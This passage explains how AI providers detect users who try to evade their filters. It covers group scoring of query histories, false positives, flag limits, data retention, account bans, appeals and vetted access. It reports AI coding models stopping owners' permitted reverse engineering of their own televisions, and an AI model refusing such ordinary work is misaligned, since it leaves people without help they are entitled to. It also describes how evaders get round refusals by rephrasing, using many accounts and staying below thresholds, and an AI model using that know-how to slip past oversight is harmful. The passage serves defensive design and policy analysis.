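The researchers tested this second method on ten simulated attackers. After 1,000 queries each, the highest individual score was 28%. The best-informed group of three scored 51% together, and the best-informed group of five scored 69%. An operator that looked only at individuals would have missed most of the danger. Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 customers can form more than eight trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues instead start with the best-informed customer and keep adding whoever increases the score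 most, which takes about 5,000 trials for a group of five.

They give no false-alarm rate, and their score doesn't measure intent, so a busy honest customer can cover as much of the tree as an attacker. The method also detects copying better than evasion. The dealer's fifty versions of one listing reveal almost nothing about how the forum treats posts on other subjects, so the dealer's score would stay low even if one of them got through.

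### Honest people who look like evaders

Someone whose harmless message is blocked by mistake often tries again, just as an evader does. The member might resubmit the gift post unchanged, then shorten it, then mention twice that the game is free. If the classifier blocks each attempt, one false positive becomes four flags on very similar texts.

The forum can reduce this problem without giving the dealer much help. If its classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, resubmitting a post unchanged reveals nothing new, so the forum can count identical copies as one flag. It can also send the third blocked version to a human reviewer instead of counting it towards a suspension. A violation confirmed by the reviewer is a better reason to suspend an account than any number of classifier flags.

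Limits on flags per account can penalize developers, because all their customers' requests may reach the AI company through one account. Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each send ten harmless requests a day. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of those requests, the developer gets 50 flags a day and would reach the limit in the earlier example on the first day. The AI company could instead limit the share of requests flagged, but a single evader could then go unnoticed in a busy app. Alternatively, the developer could attach a pseudonymous label to each customer's requests so that the company could count flags per person. This depends on the developer being honest, since a dishonest developer could invent any number of customers.

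All these methods require the operator to keep a record of what people sent. Chen and colleagues estimate that storage costs at most 14 cents a month per user of the image service, even at the maximum query rate. Privacy is a greater concern, especially for conversations with an AI model about health or family. Chen and colleagues note that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a risk, which their system reduces by storing short numerical summaries instead of full images. Li and colleagues regularly delete the stored fingerprints. In their simulation with daily deletion, the fastest attack that waited for each deletion took about three years, but someone who needed only fifty queries could finish in fifty days.

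### Bans and blocks over reverse engineering

In October 2026 many people began using AI coding tools to take control of devices they owned. 404 Media's *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* describes owners removing ads from televisions and reviving exercise mirrors that the manufacturer had disabled. This often involves reverse engineering (figuring out how a product's software works without its source code), which is also a step in many cyberattacks.

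One security researcher, who posts as log4j, says that OpenAI disabled his account. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do* (2026) reports that the email he received gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse". He had been writing about gaining administrator access to a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, and he denies using OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the ban, so this is only his side of the story. The reason he was given was a policy, with no specific request that he could dispute.

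IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) found no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking triggered the restrictions. It quotes a reply from OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni, who wrote that people should not lose their accounts simply for reverse engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them.

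Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported blocked requests but not lost accounts. BuzzArena's *Ils supprimaient la publicité de leur TV Xiaomi avec Claude* (2026) describes a journalist who had installed a tool that removed his administrator access to his own LG television. When he asked for help restoring that access, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped and offered to switch to Opus 4.8, which stopped before downloading a file with "root" in its name. According to BuzzArena, Anthropic had announced no new rule on reverse engineering.

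None of these reports establishes that either company was comparing queries across accounts, but they do show how such a comparison could go wrong. When a project becomes popular, thousands of people may send nearly identical requests within days, many of them generated by the same tool, on a subject close to one that the policy forbids. To a detector that looks for similar queries, this would look much like a coordinated attack.

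Account bans can also target the right users. In October 2025 OpenAI announced bans on accounts it had linked to North Korea, among others. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance*, the model had refused direct requests for malicious code, and the users had tried to get around the refusals by rephrasing or asking for general technical help. Investigators who read a series of such requests can consider the subject, the persistence and the links between accounts, whereas a count of flags measures only persistence.

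### Appeals and verified access

According to Kiến Thức's summary of the rules in late October 2026, Anthropic can disable an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for being created in an unsupported region. OpenAI can do so if users share accounts or keys improperly, try to get round access limits, or fail to complete an identity check when asked. The summary does not give the number of flags that leads to suspension. Keeping that number private makes it harder for an evader to stop just below it, but also leaves an honest user unsure whether trying again is safe.

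OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against suspensions, but neither promises a decision by a fixed date. OpenAI's users can follow a link in the suspension email or fill in a form. Anthropic's users must log in with the disabled account to reach the form, if the system lets them. A suspended user who opens a new account while waiting may break the rules and weaken the appeal. Restricting new accounts is a sensible way to stop an evader with 10,000 accounts, but it is hard on a person who needs the service for work.

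Verified access lets an operator accommodate some of these people before they are suspended. The operator checks who they are and why they need to ask about a restricted subject, then gives them looser filters or a higher limit on flags. Anthropic's planned vetting of biology researchers is one example. In cybersecurity, the same request can come from someone attacking a system or someone repairing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to restrict its coding models at first to prevent crime, and later put more effort into helping people fix vulnerabilities.

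Vetting can also make suspensions more accurate for everyone else. Suppose a service suspends every account that exceeds its limit on flags, and this catches 100 evaders and 1,000 honest users whose work keeps triggering the filter. About 9% of the suspended accounts belong to evaders. If vetting gives 900 of the honest users a limit high enough to avoid suspension, the service suspends 200 accounts, and half belong to evaders.

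The other 100 honest users can't easily prove a professional need or don't want to identify themselves. Someone trying to remove advertisements from their own television, for example, has no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overcautious safeguards were pushing him towards models that run on his own hardware. No AI company could count his flags when he used one of these models to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.
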